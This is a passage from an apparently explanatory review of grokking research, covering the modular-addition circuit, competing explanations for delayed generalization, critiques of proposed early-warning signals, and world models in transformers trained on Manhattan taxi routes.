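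These measures give warning well before test accuracy jumps, but they have serious weaknesses. Calculating the restricted loss requires the key frequencies, which differ from seed to seed and which the researchers got from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention that one can instead compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest value. They found that the curves looked broadly similar, but this method still requires knowing that the solution consists of frequencies. Barez and colleagues nevertheless regard grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

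The start of circuit formation also isn't enough to predict when test accuracy will jump. Memorization ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a threshold for predicting when the transition will happen. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, tells students on a course page that tracking the circuits could have predicted grokking 2,000 epochs early, although Nanda and colleagues made no such prediction in the original study.

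There is also little evidence on false alarms. In one plotted run without weight decay, the network never generalized and the excluded loss correctly never rose. Later researchers have built predictors of grokking that do not depend on this circuit.

### Why the delay occurs

The delay before test performance improves and the suddenness of the improvement need separate explanations. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the addition pairs learned the same kind of circuit with no delay. In another task, continuing a repeated sequence, they used new examples at every step, and training and test loss fell together but still sharply. A limited set of examples can therefore be necessary for the gap between training and test performance but not for an abrupt change.

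One explanation of the gap is that weight decay favours the more economical of two solutions. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small parameters. Training with weight decay minimizes

prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still reduce the prediction loss by raising its scores, but this requires larger parameters, and the second term penalizes them. Training therefore shifts towards whichever circuit gets higher scores from the same parameter size. If that circuit generalizes but takes longer to learn, the result is grokking.

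A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every example, while a circuit that calculates the answer stays just as efficient. Varma and colleagues concluded that the two must be equally efficient at some critical training-set size, and derived untested predictions from this. If a network has grokked and then trains further on a set well below that size, it should lose its ability to generalize, even if the smaller set contains no new examples. A network trained on a set near the critical size should generalize late and only partially. Their experiments confirmed both effects, and such successful predictions are stronger evidence for their explanation than a good fit to known curves. In one case of partial grokking, test accuracy levelled off at 83 per cent.

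The results for the addition circuit agree. Nanda and colleagues' networks took about 20,000 epochs to grok with a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 with 1.0, and about 3,000 with 3.0. (These times follow the plots in their appendix, since the text mistakenly swaps the first and last.) Without weight decay, the networks grokked only with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

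But weight decay can't be the general cause, because Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Later papers sometimes overlook this; *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes weight decay as essential in the original experiments. Its own result covers only two-layer networks, where weight decay acts as a threshold for the frequency structure to form. The analysis reaches this result without assuming the circuit in advance.

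Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that doesn't need weight decay. In "lazy" training, the parameters w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the network behaves like a linear approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here x is the input and ∇f describes how the output responds to a small change in each parameter. In this regime the network only recombines the random features it started with. That may be enough to fit the training set, but if those features are poorly suited to the task, the network fails on new examples. Later the network enters "rich" training, in which its features change, and it begins to generalize.

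Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It grokked while the overall size of its parameters grew, which contradicts any account that requires the parameters to shrink. They also multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay before test accuracy rose, while a small one removed it. Changing this constant alone made grokking gradually disappear in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They also saw grokking in another set of experiments with plain gradient descent, so the general cause can't be the instabilities in more elaborate training methods that other researchers had blamed.

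The two explanations fit together better than the dispute suggests. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase, in which the network reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data, towards one with smaller parameters. Weight decay can start or speed up the drift. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived how long the drift should take in linear models. When weight decay is weak, the time is proportional to

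(1 − β)/(ηλ),

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and β the momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next. Kim found that the delay in modular addition followed this scaling. Nanda and colleagues' figures roughly agree with it, since a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their time to grokking about sevenfold.

However, more weight decay doesn't always help. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarizes experiments by Manir and Rupa in which the network kept its memorized answers when weight decay was too low, and couldn't form the representation it needed when weight decay was too high. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that parameter size and the delay before generalization are often correlated, but that it is unclear whether one causes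 the other.

The long delay depends a good deal on the set-up, whatever the exact mechanism. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as what happens when a network starts from badly chosen initial parameters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, eliminated grokking on algorithmic tasks and produced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum and has no internal circuit to build. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has just acquired a world model, and the evidence for the addition network is the circuit itself.

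### Algebra with changing symbols

In the addition task, a given symbol always stands for the same number, so the network can assign it a fixed angle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this possibility in *In-Context Algebra* by training four-layer transformers on sequences of 200 facts such as "dc = c", written with 16 symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next. The facts came from groups, mathematical structures that include modular addition and the rotations and reflections of a polygon. The network had to work out from the earlier facts what each symbol did. For example, "dc = c" implies that d leaves other elements unchanged, so "dp" equals p.

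In these networks, Todd and colleagues found several symbolic methods instead of rotations, and they confirmed four of them with causal interventions. For copying, they transferred the activations of a single attention head from a sequence that contained the answer to one that didn't. This raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average.

They then tested each skill at every checkpoint, using sequences designed to require it. The network first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which symbols belong to the same group. At about that time it also began to favour the two symbols in the question as answers, which gave it about 50 per cent accuracy on questions that involve an element like d. The loss then dropped sharply as the network learned to copy an earlier fact word for word, and then to answer "ba" with "c" after seeing "ab = c". The later skills developed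 more gradually. The network improved at recognizing elements that change nothing and, in parallel, at ruling out answers that other facts excluded. Last, it began to solve some questions that require combining several facts.

The stages appeared in the same order across seeds and network sizes, but their timing varied, and most runs reached 99 per cent accuracy between steps 30,000 and 75,000. A stable order would help with early detection, because a developer who saw copying appear would know what to test for next, though not when. But Todd and colleagues could measure the stages only after working out which skills the task required.

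Their results also show how much apparent suddenness depends on the measure. They describe accuracy on questions that copying can't solve as rising abruptly, but they describe the two skills that could solve about two-thirds of those questions as arriving gradually.

### Whether a circuit for addition is a world model

Othello-GPT has to work out a board that its input never shows. The addition network receives both numbers and returns their sum, so there is no hidden state for it to track. If it has a world model, it is a model of the cyclic structure of the 113 numbers.

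The circuit qualifies as a world model under a definition that includes structure as well as state, because its angles correspond to positions on a cycle and the interventions show that the network uses them. It only partly meets the stricter conditions set by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The angle of a single number fails their "learned" condition because a linear probe can extract it from the raw input, which has a separate slot for each number. The angle of the sum meets that condition because its cosine and sine require products of the two inputs. But it fails their "emergent" condition because a linear probe can extract it from the output scores, which are sums of cosines.

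Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a different test, in which an internal model must track real regularities, connect to its target in a stable way and support reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if it predicts better than chance and allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. By this test, a network has an internal model if it calculates with five frequencies, but not if it has only memorized its equations. The test can also be met to varying degrees, which suits a circuit that takes thousands of epochs to form. Freeborn argues that neural networks often represent a subject in variables that don't match its natural ones, and a set of frequencies that changes with the seed is a good example.

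Todd and colleagues' networks are closer to Othello-GPT in this respect. The meanings of the symbols are a hidden state that changes with every sequence, and the network has to infer at least part of it. Todd and colleagues found a 16-dimensional part of the activations that represents which symbols belong to the same group. When they replaced its values with those from another sequence, 99.8 per cent of the time the network gave the answer implied by the new grouping.

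## Signals that run ahead of grokking

Restricted loss shows the addition circuit forming long before test accuracy jumps, but researchers can compute it only after reverse-engineering the trained network. In 2026, several researchers proposed signals that they calculate from gradients, parameter updates or activations, with no knowledge of the circuit. Most report that their signal changes hundreds or thousands of steps before grokking.

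### Gradient steps that do not commute

On a loss surface with a constant slope, a training step on one batch of examples, A, followed by a step on another, B, ends at the same point as B followed by A. On a curved surface, the first step changes the slope for the second, so the two orders can end at different points. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures the gap with a quantity called the commutator defect:

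D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖).

θ_AB is the parameters after a step on batch A and then one on batch B, g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting point, η is the step size and ‖ ‖ denotes length. For example, a single parameter starts at 2, with η = 0.1 and a gradient of θ for batch A and θ − 1 for batch B. With A first, the parameter moves to 1.8 and then 1.72. With B first, it moves to 1.9 and then 1.71. Dividing the gap of 0.01 by the product of the two step lengths from the starting point, 0.2 × 0.1, gives a defect of 0.5.

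For small steps, the defect is approximately

‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ × ‖g_B‖),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. This means the defect also doubles if both gradients halve while the curvature stays the same, so a rise doesn't have to mean a more curved surface.

Xu trained two-layer transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. The alarm fires when the defect exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed floor of 20. Four operations grokked, and in all 12 of those runs the alarm came before test accuracy reached 90 per cent, by 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average). The other two operations never generalized, but their defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its early value. The defect eventually rose more than 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but the two groups' curves overlap early on. A higher threshold would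 separate the groups but give less warning.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu applied the same alarm rule to two other tasks. In Dyck, the network trains on only 50 strings of brackets and learns to give the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The alarm fired before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did, and never fired in the twelfth. At the lowest learning rates, it fired 65,000 steps before grokking on Dyck and 112,000 steps before on SCAN, over 95 per cent of the time to grokking in both cases.

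Those leads are less useful than they look, because the alarm tends to fire early whatever happens later. These are the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001:

| Seed | Alarm | Test accuracy first reaches 95% | Test accuracy holds at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |

On average, the alarm came 800 steps before grokking under the looser definition and about 4,700 steps before it under the stricter one, but it did not indicate which network would grok first.

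Xu stresses that the lead grows more than proportionally with the time to grokking. Across 11 runs on SCAN, it follows a power law with an exponent of 1.18, which explains 99.0 per cent of the variation. But issuing a warning at step 1,000 of every run, without measuring anything, would give an exponent of 1.21 and explain 98.5 per cent. The power law is therefore not evidence that the defect carries information about timing.

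Xu also reports no false positives among six Dyck and SCAN controls trained without weight decay, reasoning that none of them grokked. But the false-alarm rate depends on whether the warning signal appeared in those runs.

A related signal has distinguished grokking runs from controls more reliably. It measures how far the second-strongest direction in the most recent parameter updates stands out from the third. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) found that this gap shrank 15-fold or more in all 12 grokking runs and comparably in only 1 of 24 controls. However, the shrinkage was measured between early training and after grokking, so it identifies runs that have already grokked.

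### Representations that narrow and separate

Other signals come from the activations just before the output. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly these activations vary across their d dimensions. They split the total variance into shares p₁ to p_d along perpendicular directions, then calculate

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d.

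This normalized spectral entropy is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it lies in only one. In the 128-dimensional network, it starts at about 0.78, which is equivalent to variance spread evenly over 44 directions. A value of 0.609 is equivalent to an even spread over 19.

The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds, and measured the entropy every 200 steps on 512 training examples. The networks grokked at step 14,360 on average. The often-quoted threshold of 0.609 is the mean entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. The entropy falls fairly steadily, so a run that grokked at 0.654 had apparently not yet reached 0.609, and an alarm set at that threshold would sometimes come too late.

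The reported mean lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which fires when the entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 over five measurements. It fired before grokking in all ten runs, but in only five of ten on a second task, combining permutations of five objects. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to faster grokking, which left little time for a rule that needs 1,000 steps of data.

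They also forecast the remaining time from the distance between the entropy and 0.609. For a single run, the forecast's 95 per cent range is about 6,000 steps either way. Its average error of 3 per cent applies only to forecasts made right before grokking. The claimed notice of 12,370 steps starts when the forecast first comes within 20 per cent of the true date, and someone watching the run would not know when that was.

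Falling entropy can also be a false alarm. Truong and colleagues trained a plain network without attention on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, while its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

The inter/intra-class distance ratio, from Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures whether the network keeps different answers apart. It groups held-out problems by their correct answer, finds the centre of each group's activations, and computes

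ILDR = mean squared distance between centres / mean squared distance of examples from their own centre.

If the centres are 4 units apart and each example lies 2 units from its centre, the ratio is 4²/2² = 4. The alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Over eight random seeds on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm fired 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95 per cent, with a mean lead of 950 steps.

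The alarm gives less warning when grokking happens faster. In single runs, it came 3,400 steps before grokking when the network trained on 20 per cent of the problems, and 500 steps before at 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, it came 500 steps after grokking. Some of that delay was unavoidable because the network grokked at step 3,000, when the rule takes its baseline. The alarm is also a poor guide to how close grokking is. In five other runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7 to 99 per cent.

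Every run Golwala tested eventually generalized. Computing ILDR also requires the correct answers to held-out problems, so anyone who can compute it already knows which ability to look for and can measure it directly.

### Avalanches of gradients

The most elaborate signal is based on a model of earthquakes. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, places a network's parameters on an artificial random graph and assigns each one its current gradient. Any parameter whose gradient is among the largest tenth passes 30 per cent of it to its neighbours. Any neighbours this pushes over the threshold then pass on part of theirs. This avalanche runs for at most 20 rounds, and its size is the number of transfers.

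Wang repeats this for networks of different sizes and fits the size of the largest avalanche to N^D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the "dimension". When D is 1, doubling the number of parameters doubles the largest avalanche. Random gradients give a D of about 1. In transformers that learned addition modulo 59, D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it. D instead rose from 0.90 to 1.20 in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), which used eight network sizes with six seeds each. Those networks learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs and no separate test set, so this was a sudden change in learning but not grokking in the usual sense.

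D can't give early warning of grokking in a single run, because calculating it requires a family of networks. In the addition networks, the crossing at D = 1 also appears only after Wang aligns the runs by when each one grokked.

Without that alignment, Wang compared addition networks that grokked with networks that never did, and found that D differed between the two groups 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. At epoch 100, it was about 1.02 in the networks that grokked and 1.75 in those that didn't. This is the most direct use of controls among the avalanche results, but the groups were not matched. The first group contained six chosen network widths, while the second contained every width at which a run had failed. Since D is a comparison between sizes, some of the difference may come from the mix of networks in each group.

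### What ten successes in ten runs prove

Truong and colleagues point out that their ten successes leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Suppose the entropy rule works in a share p of all such runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of ten successes in ten is then p¹⁰. For a rule that works 90 per cent of the time, this is 35 per cent, so a perfect score would be unremarkable. A standard 95 per cent interval leaves out values of p so low that the observed result would have a chance below 2.5 per cent. Its lower end is therefore the solution of

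p¹⁰ = 0.025, which is p = 0.025^(1/10) = 0.692.

A rule that misses three runs in ten is thus still just compatible with the data. The bound rises slowly with more runs:

| Successes | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 63% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a signal never fired in six control runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 46 per cent. Howe's best rule never fired in 33 blocked language-model runs, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 11 per cent. These limits hold only for runs like the ones tested. Another ten seeds of addition modulo 97 would narrow the interval for that task but provide no evidence about SCAN.

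The calculation also assumes that nobody adjusted the rule after seeing the results. If a signal drifts downwards in every run, a researcher who knows when each run grokked can usually find a threshold that the signal crosses before grokking in all ten. The researcher can also fit the rule to the data by choosing the smoothing and the measurement window. Success is stronger evidence when the threshold was fixed beforehand, because the threshold could have failed.

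The entropy threshold, for example, was derived from the same ten runs it describes, and it varies by task, from 0.589 for multiplication to 0.655 for permutations. An alarm set at 0.609 would, on average, fire after grokking on the permutation task. Golwala did better by choosing the factor of 2.5 on one seed and then keeping it. Xu's tenfold rule passed a harder test, since the same rule worked on arithmetic, Dyck and SCAN, though it missed a run outside arithmetic.

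Howe tested many such rules on 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten-digit recognition. Thresholds fitted to either task failed on the other. On arithmetic, no rule kept false alarms below 5 per cent, because networks that could never generalize often showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to. On digits, a combination of measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, but it failed when Howe changed the training method.

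One result shows the value of setting a test's criteria in advance. In Howe's first validation, a spectral signal that needed no labels appeared 34,200 steps before grokking. Howe then publicly recorded the criteria for a second test before running it. The signal fired on new runs that never generalized, and it turned out to have been detecting mainly Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of grokking.

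### Suppressing and inducing the signals

A signal can come before grokking without causing it. To test for causation, Xu found the roughly 16 directions in which a network's parameters moved most during normal training, then retrained the network with all of the gradient outside those directions removed. None of the 12 runs grokked. But confining training to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, so the result mainly shows that 16 directions are too few for grokking.

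Removing three-quarters of the remaining gradient delayed grokking by 20 to 25 per cent, while the same treatment with random directions had almost no effect. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient. Removing three-quarters of the rest therefore shrinks the whole gradient to about a quarter of its size. AdamW, the optimizer Xu used, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels the change. The experiment suggests that the balance between directions matters, but it does not isolate the defect's role.

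Inducing the signal gave mixed results. In arithmetic, Xu repeatedly pushed the parameters in the direction of the gap between θ_AB and θ_BA, and all 27 runs grokked at the usual time. On Dyck, a single push cut the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a push prevented grokking within the time allowed, while a run with mild noise grokked at 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for the untreated runs. That speed-up is doubtful, because three untreated runs at the same learning rate in Xu's main SCAN experiment grokked at 6,500 to 7,200 steps.

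During training, Truong and colleagues blended 10 per cent of another example's activations into each example's, which kept the entropy from falling as usual. Grokking came about 5,000 steps later on average. When they also kept the overall size of the parameters on its normal course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 runs grokked. This is good evidence that parameter size alone does not determine when grokking happens. It is weaker evidence for the role of entropy, because the blending also gives the output layer a mixture of two problems and may slow learning directly. Truong and colleagues list altered gradients as a possible side effect.

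Golwala also changed the learning rate or the weight decay when the ILDR alarm fired. Tripling weight decay brought grokking forward from an average of 5,567 steps to 5,000, and cutting it to a tenth delayed grokking to 16,267. This does not show that ILDR plays a causal part, because weight decay was already known to affect the timing of grokking and Golwala did not compare the results with those of making the same change at an arbitrary step.

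### Slow recovery near a tipping point

Physics and ecology give a general reason to expect a warning before a sudden change. A system nearing such a change can behave like a ball at the bottom of a bowl that is slowly becoming shallower. After each small push the ball takes longer to roll back, and random pushes carry it further from the centre. When the bowl becomes flat, the ball rolls away. The slower return is called critical slowing down, and ecologists have looked for it in lakes that suddenly turn from clear to murky.

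In the simplest model, a displacement x shrinks at a rate λx while random noise of strength σ keeps disturbing it. Then

variance of x = σ² / 2λ

correlation between measurements a time t apart = e^(−λt).

If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Both changes can be measured before the tipping point without knowing what comes after it. Similarly, each step of gradient descent multiplies a displacement in a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh, so recovery slows as the surface flattens.

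Truong and colleagues describe their forecasting formula as consistent with critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a transition. The formula makes the remaining time proportional to the entropy's distance from the threshold, raised to the power 1.65. With their fitted constants, about 5,500 steps remain at a distance of 0.1 and about 120 at 0.01. The entropy therefore falls faster as grokking approaches, and the formula includes no measurement of how quickly the network recovers.

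Larger fluctuations can also occur because the loss surface is too steep. When ηh is close to 2, a step overshoots the bottom of a steep valley and lands almost as far up the other side, so the loss oscillates. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used early oscillations as the basis of an older predictor. They measured oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps and found that their strength varied across learning rates and weight decays in a pattern resembling that of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. The method predicts whether a network will grok, but not when. They suggest that the oscillations come from movement back and forth across steep directions, and note that high learning rates can strengthen them without producing grokking.

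The theory assumes that a system rests near a stable state while conditions change slowly, so it should fail for neural networks in several situations. A network that has memorized its training set may instead be drifting across a region where the training loss is uniformly low. If the general circuit grows steadily during this drift and test accuracy jumps only once that circuit outweighs the memorized answers, as in the addition network, no stable state has to weaken first. A network may also sit on a plateau that was unstable from the start and leave it once a tiny displacement has had time to grow. Finally, a single large random step may carry a network out of a stable state that has not changed.

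Even when a stable state weakens, the change may be hard to detect. It may affect one direction among hundreds of thousands, and ordinary fluctuations in the others would hide it. The noise also varies during training because it depends on the batch size, the learning rate and how well the network fits its examples. For example, a scheduled cut in the learning rate can reduce the fluctuations just as the loss surface flattens.

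Xu's arithmetic runs show something like a weakening direction. Shortly before the commutator defect rose, the two strongest directions in an attention matrix became almost equally strong, so a small disturbance could rotate one into the other. One direction then became dominant, and test accuracy jumped. On Dyck and SCAN, however, one direction became dominant only after grokking. None of these experiments tested critical slowing down directly by slightly perturbing the network at regular intervals and measuring how long it took to return.

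## A street map of Manhattan measured at twelve checkpoints

A taxi ride through Manhattan has a hidden state, unlike a table of sums, because a list of turns determines the taxi's location without stating it. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on such lists contain a street map. They have also measured how the parts of that map develop during one training run.

### Good directions, impossible streets

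Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, wrote routes through Manhattan as sequences of symbols. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination, a series of moves in eight compass directions and a stop symbol. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of routes took the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another added simulated traffic, and a third consisted of random walks. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 1.5 billion parameters on the random walks, the largest set at 91 million sequences.

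On the usual tests, nearly all of this network's preferred next moves were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time. But legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because columns rarely fill up.

Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test, called sequence compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every move in them a probability above 1 per cent after the other. The pair failed if any move missed that threshold. The random-walk network scored 0.50, and the other two scored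 0.10 and 0.05.

Even rare failures lower the score sharply. If each continuation has 60 moves, one pair involves 1,800 checks, and a failure in about one of every 2,600 checks would lower the score to 0.50 if failures were independent. The score also depends on the probability threshold. At a threshold of 0.01 per cent, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on a companion test of whether it tells different intersections apart. At 0.0001 per cent, its compression score rose to 0.99 but its companion score fell to 0.11.

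Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the network's routes implied. They used 6,400 of its routes and added a false street only when a route required one. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, looked much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors came from an incoherent map rather than from occasional slips.

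The networks often failed to complete routes when forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the network's moves with random legal ones, it completed 74 per cent of its routes. When they instead used the legal moves to which it assigned the lowest probability, it completed 51 per cent. The networks trained on shortest paths, with or without traffic, completed none in either test.

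Random exploration also produced the better map in a much smaller world. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four-by-four grids whose place names changed with every sequence. A network trained on random walks developed a coordinate system, while networks trained to find shortest paths kept relying on the list of past directions.

### Intersections, streets and a compass

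Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, took apart the same random-walk network and found a faithful map inside it. They first averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection v, which gave a mean c_v. They then subtracted the mean over all intersections, c̄:

u_v = c_v − c̄.

The result, u_v, is the **intersection feature**, a direction in activation space that represents one intersection. The taxi's predicted position is the intersection whose mean lies closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy on new rides.

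The **teleportation edit** tests whether the network uses these features. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, one move west of its destination, while another intersection, T, lies one move south of it. The right move is east from X but north from T. Beckmann and colleagues changed the activations h at layer 11 to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

and checked whether the network now chose north. Across nearly 25,000 such scenes, the edit raised the average probability of the right move from T from 10.0 to 56.9 per cent. It worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0 per cent of the intersections they could test. On a smaller set of 200 scenes, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the features of random intersections.

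The features also carry information about streets. Beckmann and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the feature of the intersection that the move would reach. The probes' predictions were right in 89.2 per cent of cases, even when the starting intersection was absent from their training data. In a harder test, the researchers inserted an intersection feature into otherwise averaged activations and gave the network a move. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets.

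Knowing the legal moves doesn't tell the network which way to go. For that it has a **goal compass**, a plane in the activations where the angle represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. The researchers sorted positions into 16 groups by this direction and computed the mean activations μ_b for each group, with θ_b as the group's central angle. The two axes of the plane are

Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

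The compass gives the direction to the goal with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the share of rides that reached goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent, although at least 99.5 per cent of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane had almost no effect. By the standard of correspondence and use, the network has a world model with several parts, and a researcher can damage one while another keeps working.

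### How a good map gives bad directions

The network stores 4,516 intersection features largely within 244 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, a cosine of about 0.67. When the network represents one intersection with strength w, its nearest neighbour therefore also registers at about 0.67w, a difference of only 0.33w.

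When the position signal has a healthy strength of about 500, this lead is 165. When the strength is 171, the median in the worst failures, the lead is only 56, about the size of the ordinary noise in the position features. A wrong intersection can then register more strongly than the right one, and the network chooses a move that is legal there but may be illegal where the taxi is. Beckmann and colleagues reproduced this failure by weakening the signal and adding noise in rides that had been going well.

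Many of these errors are harmless because of what Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar features, so a move legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one. The network can then recover its position from the features of earlier positions in the ride. Vafa's group was more critical of such grouping in later work, which also covers planetary orbits.

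Serious failures cluster in situations that are rare in training. Rides in the map-drawing test start a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1 per cent of training positions and 5.4 per cent of test positions, but they account for 57 per cent of the illegal moves that end rides. This weakens the comparison with random errors in the 2024 study, since the network's errors are not spread at random.

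The compression score has a similar problem. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, the network had correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes, and the failure arose later, during the continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

Adding the correct intersection feature after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the share of successful detour rides from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. These gains are good evidence that misread positions cause some of the failures. But over a quarter of the detour rides still failed with the correction, so the errors it fixed do not fully explain the network's poor navigation.

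Vafa and colleagues also use a stricter test. They count a map as recovered only if the network allows exactly the right sequences, while Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and uses. A network could fail the stricter test and still have a faithful internal map. Too little training may also have contributed to the failure. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance did not converge in one pass through the random walks, which is all the large network had received. After six passes, a network 384 units wide did better on the navigation tests than the large network, which was 1,600 units wide.

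### The order in which the parts appear

To follow the map's development, Beckmann and colleagues trained a network of this smaller design for 300,000 steps and measured it at twelve checkpoints. In the table below, "legal-move sets" is the share of intersections whose average activations, passed through the network's output layer, give exactly the right set of legal moves. Always guessing the most common set would score 9.6 per cent. "Intersections decoded" is the number of intersections that the researchers could identify with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The compass error would be 90 degrees by chance. A ride stays on the map if it has no illegal moves.

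| Training step | Legal-move sets | Compass error | Intersections decoded | Rides that stay on the map | Detour rides that arrive | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4% | 86.9° | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.000 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.404 |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.025 |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 0.000 |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 21.8% | – | – | – |
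| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20.3° | 40.4% | – | – | – |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% | 0.081 |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 18.6° | 95.1% | – | – | – |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% | 59.5% | 0.329 |
| 110,000 | 99.2% | 18.3° | 99.1% | – | – | – |
| 200,000 | 98.9% | 18.5° | 99.3% | – | – | – |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.484 |

Legal moves and the compass improve first, reaching about nine-tenths of their total improvement by step 1,500, when the network still leaves the map on almost every ride. Between steps 1,500 and 10,000, the share of intersections decoded rises from 8.8 to 71.1 per cent, and the share of rides that stay on the map rises from 3.3 to 48.5 per cent.

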